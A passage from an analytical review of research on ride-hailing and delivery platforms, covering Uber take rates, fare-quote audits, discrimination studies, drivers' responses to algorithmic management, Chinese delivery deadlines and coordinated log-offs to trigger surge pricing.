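A new pay rule can make drivers' experience obsolete. To measure this, Binns and colleagues fitted a linear regression to one year's trips and used it to predict pay in another year. A linear regression is a formula that adds up weighted contributions from several facts. This one used more than 60 facts about each trip, including distance, duration, time of day and whether it involved an airport. They scored the predictions with

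$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{actual pay} - \text{predicted pay})^2}{\sum (\text{actual pay} - \text{average pay})^2}.$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. If three trips pay £8, £10 and £12, predictions of £9, £10 and £11 score 0.75. Predictions of £13, £15 and £17 score −8.4, although they get the differences between the trips right.

| Year used to fit the model | Year predicted | $R^2$ |
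|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |
| 2017 | 2023 | 0.79 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.83 |

The model fitted to 2022 data failed completely in 2023, while the one fitted to 2023 data worked well in 2024. A model fitted and tested within 2023 scored 0.86, the same as in 2022. Pay under the new system was therefore not random. Binns and colleagues conclude that the pattern changed, so drivers' old knowledge may no longer have helped, but that drivers could gradually learn the new pattern if Uber didn't change it again.

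The last two rows weaken the first part of that conclusion. If dynamic pay had made all earlier experience useless, a model fitted to 2017 data should not have predicted 2023 so well. The score of −54 is also suspiciously bad, since it means the squared errors were 55 times as large as those from guessing the average. A linear model can fail like this when a column in the data changes its meaning, as the fare column did in 2022 and again in 2023. Binns and colleagues don't say whether the model used that column.

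The test also concerns pay for trips whose details the model already has. A driver planning an evening's work has a harder task, because they have to guess which trips will come up and how long they will wait between them.

### Records that American drivers collect

American organisers have built tools that pool drivers' own records. An early one, the Shipt Calculator, used couriers' screenshots to track their pay at the grocery service Shipt. It showed that a new pay algorithm affected couriers unevenly, much as Binns and colleagues later found among Uber drivers.

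*FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automatically collects data on drivers' past trips and estimates take rates. The researchers developed it with a union in Colorado, where a bill on transparency in ride-hailing had failed in 2023. Some organisers believed that legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed more than 76,000 trips. Organisers reported that the results helped them shape and pass a new bill, which requires companies to tell drivers more about a trip before they accept it.

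The union's members first wanted to investigate misleading bonus offers, but drivers would have had to screenshot each offer within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. Calacci and colleagues and the union decided to study take rates instead. Drivers can retrieve records of completed trips later, but offers that expire or that drivers refuse are much harder to recover. As a result, outside audits provide more evidence about how platforms divide fares than about which drivers they offer trips to.

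Getting data from the companies is difficult even where the law grants a right to it. Worker Info Exchange often had to press the companies for replies, and according to Calacci and colleagues, some companies failed to comply.

### What Uber keeps in the United States

In June 2026, Len Sherman of Columbia Business School published a study of three veteran Uber drivers. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* reports that they worked in Dallas, Miami and Tampa and completed about 50,000 trips over nine years. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) summarises the results. At first, the drivers kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar that riders paid. This fell to about 60 cents when Uber cut pay before it went public in 2019. After mid-2022, when Uber began setting fares and pay separately for each trip, fares kept rising but pay stagnated, and by 2026 Uber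 was taking more than half of what riders paid.

Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026) reports that each of the three drivers had worked in one city for at least five years, mostly on Uber's standard service. An influx of new drivers therefore can't explain the trend, though it could explain one in a citywide average. But three drivers are too few to establish Uber's average take rate in three cities, let alone nationally. They may also have changed which trips they chose over the nine years.

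A larger dataset supports the same conclusion but gives a lower figure. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), a report from a drivers' union, uses tax records for more than 1.4 million trips. It puts Uber's average take per trip at $4.69 in 2019 and $13.06, or 35% of the fare, in 2024.

Uber disputes the way these studies treat insurance. American states require expensive cover for ride-hailing trips, and Uber pays for it. In its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), Uber says it keeps around 20% of the fare on average after insurance. It puts insurance at 31% of the average fare in California, 17% in Florida and 15% in Texas. Ismail's *20% of Your Uber Fare Actually Goes to Insurance Alone* (2026) reports a similar outside estimate from Gridwise, a company that analyses gig-work data, which found that insurance takes an average of 21% of the fare across the country.

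Insurance explains much of the gap between Uber's figure and Sherman's, but probably not all of it. Sherman's drivers worked in Texas and Florida. If Uber took half of their fares, subtracting Uber's own insurance figures for those states leaves 33% to 35% of fares. The rest of the gap could come from other deductions or from unusual trips. British take rates are not directly comparable with these figures, because drivers there pay for insurance themselves.

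Riders in the western states evidently didn't get lower fares when insurance costs fell. California lowered the insurance cover it required, and insurance costs per ride in those states fell by 20.6% in the year to early 2026. Over the same period, fares there rose by 3.4% and the platforms' fees by 29.1%, according to Ismail.

Sherman also compared 100 nearly identical trips by one driver on the same 60-mile route. The amount Uber listed for insurance and operating expenses ranged from $13.75 to $50, and the day, time and type of service did not explain the variation. The amount was higher when the rider paid more and when the driver got less. Sellers concludes that the algorithm is "pricing workers" rather than risk.

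Sherman's correlation may partly reflect arithmetic. A fare has to cover the driver's pay, the insurance line and Uber's other fees, so a high fare or low pay leaves more money for the insurance line and those fees. The correlation does suggest, more narrowly, that the insurance line is a poor guide to what it cost to insure a particular trip. In a statement that Jalopnik quotes, Uber says the amount "is not specifically tied to per-trip insurance costs".

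Sellers goes further and says the study shows how algorithms find the least a worker will accept. Neither Sherman's data nor the British data can show this. A researcher would need to see what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip, including the offers they refused.

A higher take rate does not necessarily mean lower pay. Gridwise figures in Consumer Reports show that average fares rose by 9.6% in 2025 and drivers' hourly pay by 3.6%, slightly more than the 2.7% rise in consumer prices.

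### Receipts from both sides

Consumer Reports collected receipts from both the rider and the driver, so it did not have to reconstruct fares. Volunteers in Portland, Oregon, requested rides until the app matched them with a driver from a group recruited through a drivers' union. Uber and Lyft took between 43% and 49.5% of these fares.

On one driver's six trips, the driver got $66.73 and Uber got $58.41, not counting city and airport fees.

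Uber objected that the riders and drivers in the test were only a few feet apart. Uber sets the rider's fare before it finds a driver, but part of the driver's pay depends on the distance to the pickup, so a test with almost no pickup distance makes the take rate look higher than it usually is. The objection is sound, but it may not change the result much. Princeton researchers calculated averages from other Oregon trip data for Consumer Reports and found that Uber took 44% and Lyft 52%.

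### The same route on many phones

Most of the Consumer Reports investigation concerned what riders pay. In March and April 2026, volunteers checked prices on 30 routes in 17 states, half of them on Uber and half on Lyft. Including the in-person tests in Portland, 174 people took part. They generally checked a route within six minutes of one another, often within the same minute. Consumer Reports sorted the quotes for each route into groups of similar prices and compared the highest group with the lowest. The median difference across the 30 routes was 42.4%.

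Most riders did not see differences that large. For an Uber trip from Chinatown in Manhattan to Queens, 17 volunteers got quotes between $47.94 and $47.96. Ten others were quoted less and two slightly more. Uber calculated from the data it received that more than 80% of fares before discounts were within 5% of the median for their route.

Both descriptions can be right, because the gap between extremes is a poor measure of typical quotes. The gap also tends to grow with the number of people checking. If one quote in 20 is unusually high, ten volunteers have a 40% chance of seeing at least one, and 50 volunteers have a 92% chance.

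Consumer Reports first published a median difference of 49.8% but later corrected it. Uber had used the anonymised data to identify the volunteers and found three errors, one of them from a person who had priced advance bookings by mistake. Removing the faulty quotes, mainly that person's five, lowered the median to 42.4%.

Uber and Lyft attribute the price differences to changes in the market. Uber says that prices can change within seconds, that two phones side by side can report different locations, and that it briefly holds a quote while the rider decides. Screenshots taken in the same minute may therefore show prices from different moments. Lyft says that dozens of people checking one route could look like a rise in demand. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who has audited both companies' pricing for San Francisco, doubts that a few dozen people could have that effect in the places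 tested. Consumer Reports did not control for the number of nearby drivers or their estimated arrival times, so it can't rule out market conditions as a cause of the smaller differences.

Discounts are easier to interpret. Eighteen volunteers checked the price of an Uber trip in the Phoenix area at 5:47 p.m. Before discounts, their fares were roughly $55 to $60, a difference of about 9%. Thirteen had promotions, and the final prices ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a difference of 38%. On a Lyft route in Atlanta, fares were about $13 to $15 before discounts and $2.28 to $14.99 after.

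Uber and Lyft deny using personal data to set base fares, but both say they use it to choose promotions. The final price after a discount can therefore depend on personal data even if the base fare doesn't. An economist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, estimated that the share of rides with an advertised discount rose from 1.9% in 2023 to 21.25% in 2025 at Lyft, and from 8.5% to 11.67% at Uber.

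Consumer Reports judged 12.4% of the advertised discounts to be fake because the discounted price was about what other riders were paying without a discount. On a Florida route, for example, one volunteer saw $82.08 crossed out and replaced by $65.95, while 40 others saw prices between $65.93 and $65.99.

Uber replied that a median for a route is not the true price of any particular trip. If a ride costs $12 and a promotion takes off $1, the rider has saved $1 even if most people on that route pay $10. This defence is reasonable where prices vary continuously, but it doesn't explain why a discounted price would be within a few cents of 40 ordinary ones. Uber has a better explanation for the Florida case. The volunteer's screen showed the words "Fares lower than usual", which Uber describes as a comparison with past prices, not a discount. If so, the arithmetic is correct, and the dispute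 is over whether riders understand a crossed-out price that way.

### Neighbourhoods, names and drivers' choices

Fares can also differ systematically between groups of riders. Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to disclose trip data, and Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan used such data in a 2021 study of neighbourhoods. According to Consumer Reports, research on Chicago found higher fares for trips connected with lower-income and nonwhite neighbourhoods. Lyft called the research deeply flawed because it relied on the make-up of neighbourhoods rather than data about individuals.

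Finding that fares differ between neighbourhoods is not enough to identify the cause. The fare formula alone can produce a difference. If every trip costs $3 plus $1.50 a mile, a 2-mile trip costs $3 a mile and a 10-mile trip costs $1.80 a mile, so residents who mostly take short trips pay more per mile even though the formula is the same for everyone. Insurance could also contribute. Gridwise found that it cost 37.6% more in Chicago's 20 lowest-income postal areas than elsewhere in the metropolitan area. If Uber and Lyft pass that cost on to riders, fares will be higher there even if their software has no information about race or income.

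Drivers' choices can have the same effect. If drivers avoid an area, fewer of them are nearby when someone requests a ride, and surge pricing raises the fare. The software responds to the shortage in the same way whether drivers are busy elsewhere or prejudiced against the area.

Yanbo Ge, Christopher Knittel, Don MacKenzie and Stephen Zoepf examined drivers' choices more directly in a field experiment in Seattle and Boston. Research assistants requested rides on set routes and recorded their waits and cancellations. In Seattle, Black riders waited longer. In Boston, the same riders used accounts under different names, and Uber drivers cancelled more often when the name sounded African American. The Boston comparison is especially informative because the rider stays the same while the name changes. Higher prices in a neighbourhood could come from the formula, the costs or the drivers, but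 cancelling an accepted trip after seeing the rider's name is the driver's own decision.

Software can still spread the effect of such decisions. Lyft's matching weight falls as the probability of cancellation rises, and Binns and colleagues list that probability among the factors in Uber's fares and pay. A match worth $20 if the trip goes ahead has an expected value of $18 with a 10% chance of cancellation and $14 with a 30% chance. If drivers cancel more often on riders from one district, and the software learns to predict cancellations from the pickup location, it could rank everyone there lower. Even drivers who would never discriminate would then receive fewer of those requests. None of these studies tested whether this happens. To test it, an auditor would need the predicted cancellation rates as well as the fares.

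### How riders respond

Riders who dislike a price can check another app, wait for the price to change or give up on the trip. Uber's fare changes in the United States showed the combined effect of these choices on travel, but not how many of the riders Uber lost had switched to Lyft.

Comparing apps is worth more when prices vary for no obvious reason. Suppose each of two apps is equally likely to quote $36, $40 or $44, independently of the other. A rider who checks one app pays $40 on average, while a rider who checks both and takes the lower quote pays an average of $38.22. Checking the second app takes a minute or so. The saving shrinks if both apps raise their prices together, as they are likely to do after a concert.

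Chet Mehta, a retired engineer in Austin, told Consumer Reports about comparing prices more often and taking more rides in Waymo's driverless cars. One reason was doubt about whether drivers were getting a fair share. In a national survey of 2,183 adults for the same investigation, more than half thought most or all of a fare should go to the driver, and 2% thought most or all should go to the company.

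Riders also take their complaints to drivers. Several drivers in Colorado told Calacci and colleagues that passengers had got into the car angry at the price and calmed down when the driver showed them what the trip paid. These conversations with passengers helped give the union the idea of measuring take rates. In Britain, Uber forbids drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

Waiting helps when a surge is brief, but less so for someone with an appointment. Cancelling after the match also hurts the driver, who may already be on the way. An audit of quotes doesn't record any of this, because volunteers who only check a price don't reveal whether they would have taken the ride.

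People with few alternatives can respond to higher fares only by travelling less. Gretchen Forsyth, a 75-year-old in a suburb of Las Vegas who is legally blind, uses Uber and Lyft to get to shops and doctors and tries to limit these rides to a few a week. A pricing algorithm trained on completed trips would have no data on the rides she decided not to take.

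## Field studies of how workers learn and respond

Company records also leave out drivers' reasons. They can show that a driver refused a trip, but not whether it was because of low pay, a distant pickup or a worrying passenger rating. To find out, researchers interview drivers, read the forums where drivers trade advice, and spend time with them between trips.

### How drivers work out the rules

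Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) conducted one of the first such studies, *Working with Machines*, when Uber and Lyft were still new. They interviewed 21 drivers in 13 American cities, all but two of them part-time, along with 12 passengers, and read 128 forum posts. The drivers knew that requests generally went to the closest car, but not what other factors mattered. One had learned that Lyft offered more distant pickups the longer a driver had been waiting, and switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid them. Other Lyft drivers blamed distant requests on a software error, or thought that drivers with better ratings got the close ones. They either made the long drive or refused it, which lowered their acceptance rate, the share of offered trips that a driver accepts.

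Drivers were more willing to take a poor trip if they could see a reason for it. One drove 17 miles to a pickup because hardly anyone else was working. Another refused a pickup over ten minutes away, believing that three free cars were right next to the passenger. Lee and colleagues suggest that explaining assignments would lead drivers to accept more of them. Explanations could also lead drivers to accept fewer, since the driver at the traffic lights used knowledge the others lacked to avoid long pickups.

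Forums helped most with questions that other drivers could answer from experience. A new driver with a rating of 4.63 asked how to raise it and got about 50 comments within two hours. Questions about dispatch and surge mostly got sympathy and jokes, because the other drivers didn't know the answers either.

Drivers in Jakarta have more organised ways to share what they know. For *Algorithmized Not Atomized* (2023), Qadri visited 30 communities of motorbike-taxi drivers who work for the apps Grab and Gojek, meeting five to 15 drivers at each interview. The communities have elected officers, WhatsApp groups and roadside shelters called basecamps, where experienced drivers explain how to recover a blocked account or recognise a fake order. Traditional motorbike-taxi drivers could pick up passengers only at their own stand and saw drivers from other stands as rivals. The apps send drivers all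 over the city, so knowing drivers in other districts became useful. In a separate Jakarta study, which Binns and colleagues summarise, Qadri and Catherine D'Ignazio found that drivers develop their own views of the market, which sometimes challenge the platform's view and sometimes complement it.

### Accepting and refusing trips

Drivers often accept trips they don't want. For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) followed five Uber driver forums for nine months, collected about 1,350 items and interviewed seven drivers. They concluded that Uber controlled supposedly independent drivers indirectly, through incentives and by withholding information. At the time, Uber still hid destinations and demanded acceptance rates of 80% or 90%, and drivers who cancelled unprofitable trips risked losing their accounts.

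A driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, complained of driving 15 minutes to pick up someone going half a mile. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare left the driver at most $3.20. At that fare, the Raleigh driver would have earned less than $11 an hour before costs, assuming the ride itself took three minutes.

The drivers Lee and colleagues studied felt the same pressure. At night, some women refused male passengers who had no photo, and each refusal counted against them like any other. Drivers who wrote to the company to explain a refusal often got no answer.

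Acceptance data don't distinguish drivers who want a trip from those who accept it out of fear. Suppose a platform offers a $6 trip to 100 drivers. Sixty think it is worth taking, and another 30 accept only to protect their acceptance rate. If the software aims for 85% acceptance, it will lower the pay because 90 drivers accepted, even though 40 of the 100 thought the pay was already too low.

Refusals can lead the software to err in the other direction, because the records can overstate how much couriers need to be paid. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) draws on 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers at ten food and grocery delivery platforms. Some couriers had noticed that the fee rose when nobody took an order, so they refused orders they would have delivered for the original fee. One platform capped the fee at £45 and began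 telling customers that no courier was available if an order had been refused for 15 minutes.

Drivers also suspect penalties that appear in no written rule. *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (Solman, 2017) quotes a driver who ignored requests for UberPool, Uber's shared rides, and stopped getting them after two or three days. The driver believed this was a punishment but was happy about it. Software that predicts who will accept a trip could produce the same result even if nobody meant to punish the driver. Other drivers accepted the first UberPool passenger and then logged off to avoid a detour for a second. In the data, these trips look like shared rides for which no second passenger was found.

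### Where drivers wait

More than half of the drivers in Lee and colleagues' interviews ignored the surge map. Surges came and went too quickly to plan around, sometimes within seconds, and a driver who reached one could still get a request from outside it at the normal price. Other drivers thought surge pricing was unfair to passengers, or drove mainly for companionship. One trusted their 35 years of living in the city more than the map.

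"Don't chase the surge" was standard advice to beginners on the forums that Rosenblat and Stark followed, and the arithmetic often supports it. A driver who earns $24 an hour gives up $4 by driving ten minutes to a surge. If the surge adds $8 to a trip, the drive is worthwhile only if the chance of getting a surged trip is above 50%, and fuel costs raise that threshold.

The partial failure of Uber's surge map showed how much the map influenced drivers, and these accounts suggest why many ignored it. If drivers stay away because they expect the surge to end before they arrive, a longer surge may attract more of them than a higher one.

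Many drivers kept to areas they liked. Some worked downtown at lunchtime to get a run of short trips, and others stayed in residential districts in the evening so they could take people to bars without having to pick up drunk passengers. After a long trip out of their area, drivers switched off the app until they were back. The platform therefore recorded fewer available drivers than there were on the road, and it had no record of refused trips to explain the difference.

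The opposite error is also possible. Drivers who wanted a break during an hourly pay promotion parked among other drivers' cars, where a request would probably go to somebody else, and the software still counted them as available. Surge pricing depends on the number of available drivers, so both habits can distort prices.

### Several apps and false locations

*Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) divides drivers' responses into guessing how the system works, resisting it, gaming it and switching to another system. The wider project drew on interviews with 34 drivers in London and New York and more than 1,000 forum posts. A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms* (Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2021), added interviews with Uber executives and engineers.

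Most of the drivers in this research also used apps such as Lyft, Juno or Gett and took whichever trip came first. Each company therefore overcounts its available drivers. If 100 drivers wait with the same two apps open, each company counts 100, but the two have only 100 between them. A driver who has just accepted a trip on one app may let an offer on the other expire, and the second company then records a refusal that had nothing to do with its pay.

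Some couriers use software that reports a false location, so that they get orders near a busy restaurant without being there. In Indonesia, drivers have used similar tools to stay at a basecamp when the dispatch software favoured those who kept moving. The platform then sends an order to somebody who is further away than the reported location, so the food waits and a courier who is actually nearby loses the job.

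Managers told Dasgupta and colleagues that they often discovered such practices by luck, or a week or two late. They noticed some only after most couriers in a city had adopted them. To check a courier's location, one company looked at the phone's signal strength and whether it was on Wi-Fi or a mobile network. Another manager would ask the restaurant whether the courier had collected the food in person.

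Some couriers marked orders as delivered without delivering them. One platform introduced a two-digit code that the customer gives the courier at the door, and reports of such orders fell from about 2% to about 0.2%. The original 2% may include false reports from customers, which would look the same as thefts by couriers. Honest couriers now also spend time asking for the code.

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers who exploit a gap help the platform find and close it, which can leave all couriers with less freedom. How quickly this happens depends on the company's priorities. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 everybody knew about the fraud, but nobody cared because the business was growing.

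### Bonuses and messages that keep drivers online

Uber has also offered some drivers guaranteed hourly earnings, on conditions that made the work much less flexible. According to Rosenblat and Stark, a driver typically had to accept 90% of requests, complete a trip every hour, be online for at least 50 minutes of each hour and keep a high rating. Suppose the guarantee is $22 an hour and a driver who meets these conditions earns $85 in fares over five hours. Uber then adds $25. If the driver gets ten requests in that time, they can refuse one and still receive the $25, but they lose it if they refuse a second.

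A bonus for completing a set number of trips has a similar effect as a driver nears the target. For example, a driver offered $60 for completing 40 trips in a week might have finished 37 by Sunday evening. If trips pay $9 and take half an hour, including waiting, the driver normally makes $18 an hour. With the bonus, the last three trips bring in $87 in an hour and a half, or $58 an hour. After that, the rate drops back to $18.

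Drivers in Möhlmann and Zalmanson's research believed that Uber stopped sending them trips when they came close to a bonus. Their suspicion is understandable, because the company would save $60 if the fortieth trip never arrived, but chance alone would also produce many long waits just before a bonus. If requests come at random and waits average ten minutes, about one driver in seven will wait more than 20 minutes for the last trip, and drivers remember those waits rather than the shorter ones. A researcher could test the suspicion by comparing the waits of drivers who are one trip short with those of other drivers nearby at the same time.

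Uber also sent messages to drivers who were about to stop. In one, it asked whether they were sure they wanted to go offline, told them demand was very high in their area, and ended with "Make more money, don't stop now!" Some drivers on the forums thought the company was exaggerating, while others kept driving, sometimes despite considerable fatigue. Uber described current and predicted demand in much the same language. When a driver complained that a night Uber had predicted would be huge was dead, a support agent replied that the company had based the prediction on previous years.

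Forum posts can't show how many hours these messages add. There is better evidence on pay from a randomised experiment in Boston, in which the economists Joshua Angrist, Sydnee Caldwell and Jonathan Hall offered some Uber drivers a temporary chance to keep the whole fare. Those drivers worked more hours. Their result doesn't show that a message without money has the same effect, or that a target works as well as a plain raise of the same cost.

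Uber overhauled its driver app in 2018 and tied more rewards to individual performance. Vasudevan and Chan (2022), in *Gamification and work games*, analysed how drivers described the new app and found that some resisted it by inventing games of their own. A driver who is pursuing a goal other than the bonus will respond less to it than the company expects.

### Delivery deadlines in China

The best-known case of workers' responses feeding back into an algorithm comes from China's two largest meal-delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me. Each order had a deadline, and couriers lost money if they missed it. *Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) describes deadlines of around 30 minutes that included the restaurant's cooking time and allowed too little time for weather and traffic.

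In September 2020, the magazine Renwu published a six-month investigation, which Chuang (2020) translated into English. Renwu reported that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018.

Meituan began replacing the human dispatchers at its delivery stations with software in 2015, according to Caixin Global's *Driven by algorithms, food giants' delivery riders win small reprieve* (2020). The software planned deliveries using the restaurant's location, the preparation time and couriers' riding speed. Couriers who were about to be late sped up, ran red lights or rode against traffic. The software learned from their faster times and shortened later deadlines. Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who had studied couriers since 2017, told Renwu that couriers were training the algorithm to require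 more speed by riding faster.

Delivery deadlines can keep getting shorter without anyone ordering it. Suppose the software sets each new deadline 5% above the latest average delivery time, and couriers aim to arrive 10% early in case a lift is slow or a customer doesn't answer. If they arrive that early on average, each new deadline will be 5.5% shorter than the last.

| Round | Deadline | Average delivery time |
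|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 min | 36.0 min |
| 2 | 37.8 min | 34.0 min |
| 3 | 35.7 min | 32.1 min |
| 4 | 33.8 min | 30.4 min |

After three updates, the time couriers have for the same trip has fallen by more than six minutes. A rise in late deliveries would signal to the software that the deadline is too short, but couriers take risks to avoid being late. Those who can't keep up may quit, which also removes their slower times from the data.

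Couriers also reported that the app directed them against traffic, according to Caixin Global's *Meituan offers glimpse into how takeout delivery times are set* (2021). The cause could be similar, since software that learns from couriers' tracks may treat an illegal short cut as an ordinary route if enough of them take it.

Accident figures are alarming but don't isolate the effect of deadlines. Yao's *Delivery riders trending for wrong reasons* reports police figures for Shanghai. In the first half of 2017, an accident killed or injured someone every two and a half days on average, or about 72 cases. In the first half of 2019, accidents involving delivery services killed five people and injured 324. Deliveries also grew in those two years, and the two figures may not cover the same kinds of accident. Lion Rock Tales' *China's food delivery drivers ride the gig economy wave* cites an online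 article that misreported the 2017 figure as one courier's death every two and a half days.

Both companies responded within about a day of Renwu's report. According to Sixth Tone, Ele.me said it would stop punishing couriers with good records for late deliveries, and Meituan promised an eight-minute buffer. Ele.me also planned a button for customers willing to wait five or ten minutes longer. Many people criticised the button for making customers responsible for couriers' safety.

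In July 2021, Chinese regulators told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess couriers, and to relax deadlines where appropriate. That September, Meituan said it used the longest of four estimates of delivery time, one from a predictive model and three intended as safeguards. Using the longest protects couriers if one estimate is too short, but it protects them less if the safeguards also rely on records of couriers who were rushing. National rules in force since March 2022 require platforms to protect workers' rights in the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, hours and penalties. In 2025, Meituan said it would phase out pay deductions for lateness by the end of that year.

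Ending the deductions addresses the loop more directly than a buffer does, because couriers no longer lose pay for being late and the software gets more realistic data. Couriers may not slow down much, though, because those who earn a fee per delivery still make more by riding faster, and they also have customers to please. *Hunger for profit*, Jenny Chan's study of Chinese couriers based on observation and interviews, found that customer feedback and data-driven surveillance pushed them to work harder. To find out whether the reforms made the work safer, researchers would need riding speeds and injuries per delivery from before and after each change.

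### How common the responses are

Interviews can establish that a practice exists and why somebody does it, but they are a poor way to measure how common it is. "More than half" of Lee and colleagues' 21 drivers could mean 11. Those drivers were volunteers who answered advertisements, but even if they had been a random sample, the true share among all drivers could plausibly have been anywhere from about 30% to 74%. Rosenblat and Stark warn that forum users may hold stronger opinions than other drivers, or may have gone online because they had a problem.

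Surveys can reach more people, but small ones have the same weakness. Reporters for the Rainforest Journalism Fund surveyed 40 Grab and Gojek drivers in Indonesia and found that most worked all day for little money. A 50% result from a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A larger survey would reduce the margin, but it could still undercount drivers who fake their location, because they have good reason not to say so.

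A driver's own records may be more reliable than survey answers for practices that leave a trace, such as refusing trips. However, the records that British drivers obtained from Uber cover only one app.

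## Coordinated action by drivers and couriers

A driver can fake a location or refuse a low-fare trip alone. Surge prices, however, depend on how many drivers are available, a number that one driver barely changes but a large group can change a lot. Some drivers and couriers have agreed to log off or refuse orders together.

### Logging off at Reagan National Airport

The best-known case comes from Reagan National Airport, which serves Washington, D.C. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, a local television report from May 2019, described a lot where 120 to 150 Uber and Lyft drivers waited, sometimes for hours, for the evening rush. Several times a night, they all turned off their apps for a minute or two. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised fares. The drivers then turned their apps back on and took trips at the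 higher price.

Drivers knew when planes would land and logged off five minutes before, according to *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted* (Youn and Theodorou, 2019). One driver said the surge reached $10 or $12, and sometimes $19. Business Insider reports that drivers also showed a station how they could double the price of a $10 ride. They complained that Uber took 35% to 40% of the fare, and some said they would rather not inflate prices but felt forced to.

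Lyft responded to the log-offs by saying that "fraudulent behavior" could cost drivers their accounts. Uber said the practice was neither widespread nor allowed, and that it had technical safeguards against it. Drive United, a drivers' group, did not deny the log-offs but described them as cooperation within the companies' terms. A month later, drivers from across the country told WJLA that they also coordinated log-offs, according to Salon (2019). In China, Didi had seen drivers switch off together, according to company researchers cited in Tripathy's 2021 dissertation, *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies*.

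None of these accounts includes records of the drivers' earnings. Lior Zalmanson, whose research on Uber drivers in 2016 and 2017 had found similar attempts, told ABC News that only Uber could detect the practice with near certainty.

The surges that drivers described at Reagan National were dollar amounts added to the fare. Additive surge gives a single driver less reason to refuse short trips, but it does not stop a group of drivers from creating the surge.

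### When logging off pays

*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, by Malte Schröder and colleagues, reduces the drivers' choice to a game between two people. Two drivers wait for an average of $D$ riders, where $D$ is between 1 and 2. Each driver either stays online or logs off briefly. If $S$ drivers are visible to the software, the fare is

$$p = p_{\text{base}} + p_{\text{surge}}\,\frac{D-S}{D} \quad \text{when } S < D,$$

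and just the base fare otherwise. Here $p_{\text{surge}}$ is the maximum surge, which applies when no driver is visible. The driver receives the whole fare.

If only one driver logs off, the other is sure to get a rider at a slightly higher fare, and the driver who logged off gets a trip only if a second rider turns up. If both log off, they return together at the maximum fare and have an equal chance of getting a trip. With a base fare of $10 and a maximum surge of $5, a driver can expect the following:

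| Riders for the two drivers | Both stay on | You stay on, the other logs off | You log off, the other stays on | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6.00 | $10.83 | $2.17 | $9.00 |
| 1.6 | $8.00 | $11.88 | $7.13 | $12.00 |
| 1.8 | $9.00 | $12.22 | $9.78 | $13.50 |

With 1.2 riders, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each driver earns more by staying on, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both logged off. With 1.6 riders, it is stable for both to log off or for both to stay on, because each driver does better by doing what the other does. If one logs off, for example, the other earns $12.00 by logging off too and $11.88 by staying on. Trust matters most in this case, and drivers who share a parking lot can check each other's phones to see who has logged off. With 1.8 riders, each driver earns more by logging off, whatever the other does.

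These figures assume that riders will pay any price. If each extra dollar deters 3% of riders, the 1.8-rider game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Two drivers who both log off can expect $11.48 each, but either could make $12.22 by staying online while the other logs off. Drivers therefore have more to gain from a joint log-off where riders have few alternatives, such as late at night at an airport.

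Schröder and colleagues also simulated an airport with 160 drivers, two potential riders a minute and a base fare of $16. When everyone stayed online, drivers earned $12 an hour. Their combined earnings were highest when about 57% of them were offline at any time. The fare then rose to $27.14, and drivers earned an average of $14.39 an hour, 20% more. About 29% of potential riders gave up, so completed trips fell from 120 an hour to about 85.

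That average includes the offline drivers, who earn nothing until their turn to work. Drivers would have to keep taking turns offline, even though each could earn more by staying online. When the simulated drivers would stay offline for at most 20 minutes, and only once between trips, the steady high fare broke up into short, repeated spikes.

### Looking for log-offs in price data

Uber's real fares at Reagan National had similar spikes. Schröder and colleagues collected about 28 million Uber price estimates between May 31 and June 25, 2019, for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. Fares from the airport rose for hours during the commute, as expected in heavy traffic. Between 7 p.m. and 3 a.m., they also surged repeatedly by about $10 for around 20 minutes at a time.

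Passenger arrivals did not explain the surges well. The number of seats on landing planes correlated only weakly with the surge, at about 0.3 on the evening examined most closely, and Uber's premium service at the same airport hardly surged at all.

To find other places with this pattern, the researchers separated slow price changes, which mostly reflect traffic, from fast ones caused by surge pricing. Routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai had frequent, large and fast changes like those at Reagan National. Routes from the airports in Brussels and Johannesburg had almost none.

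The study calls artificial shortages a likely explanation for the similar patterns but says the prices do not prove it. The researchers couldn't see how many drivers were online in any of these places. Train stations often had strong surges too, and a full train can produce a real burst of requests. Even at Reagan National, where drivers had admitted to logging off, nobody outside Uber could tell which surges they had caused. Uber could test the explanation by checking whether many drivers in the same lot went offline within seconds of each other just before a surge and came back during it.

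### Caps and floors on prices

After the first reports, the surge at Reagan National was capped. Schröder and colleagues doubt that such caps help. In their model with many drivers, the surge equals the maximum surge multiplied by the share of drivers who are offline. If the maximum is $20, drivers get a $6 surge when 30% of them log off. If the maximum falls to $10, 60% must log off to get the same surge, but the fare, the drivers' combined earnings and the number of riders served don't change. A $5 maximum would rule out a $6 surge, so a tight enough cap does limit what drivers can gain.

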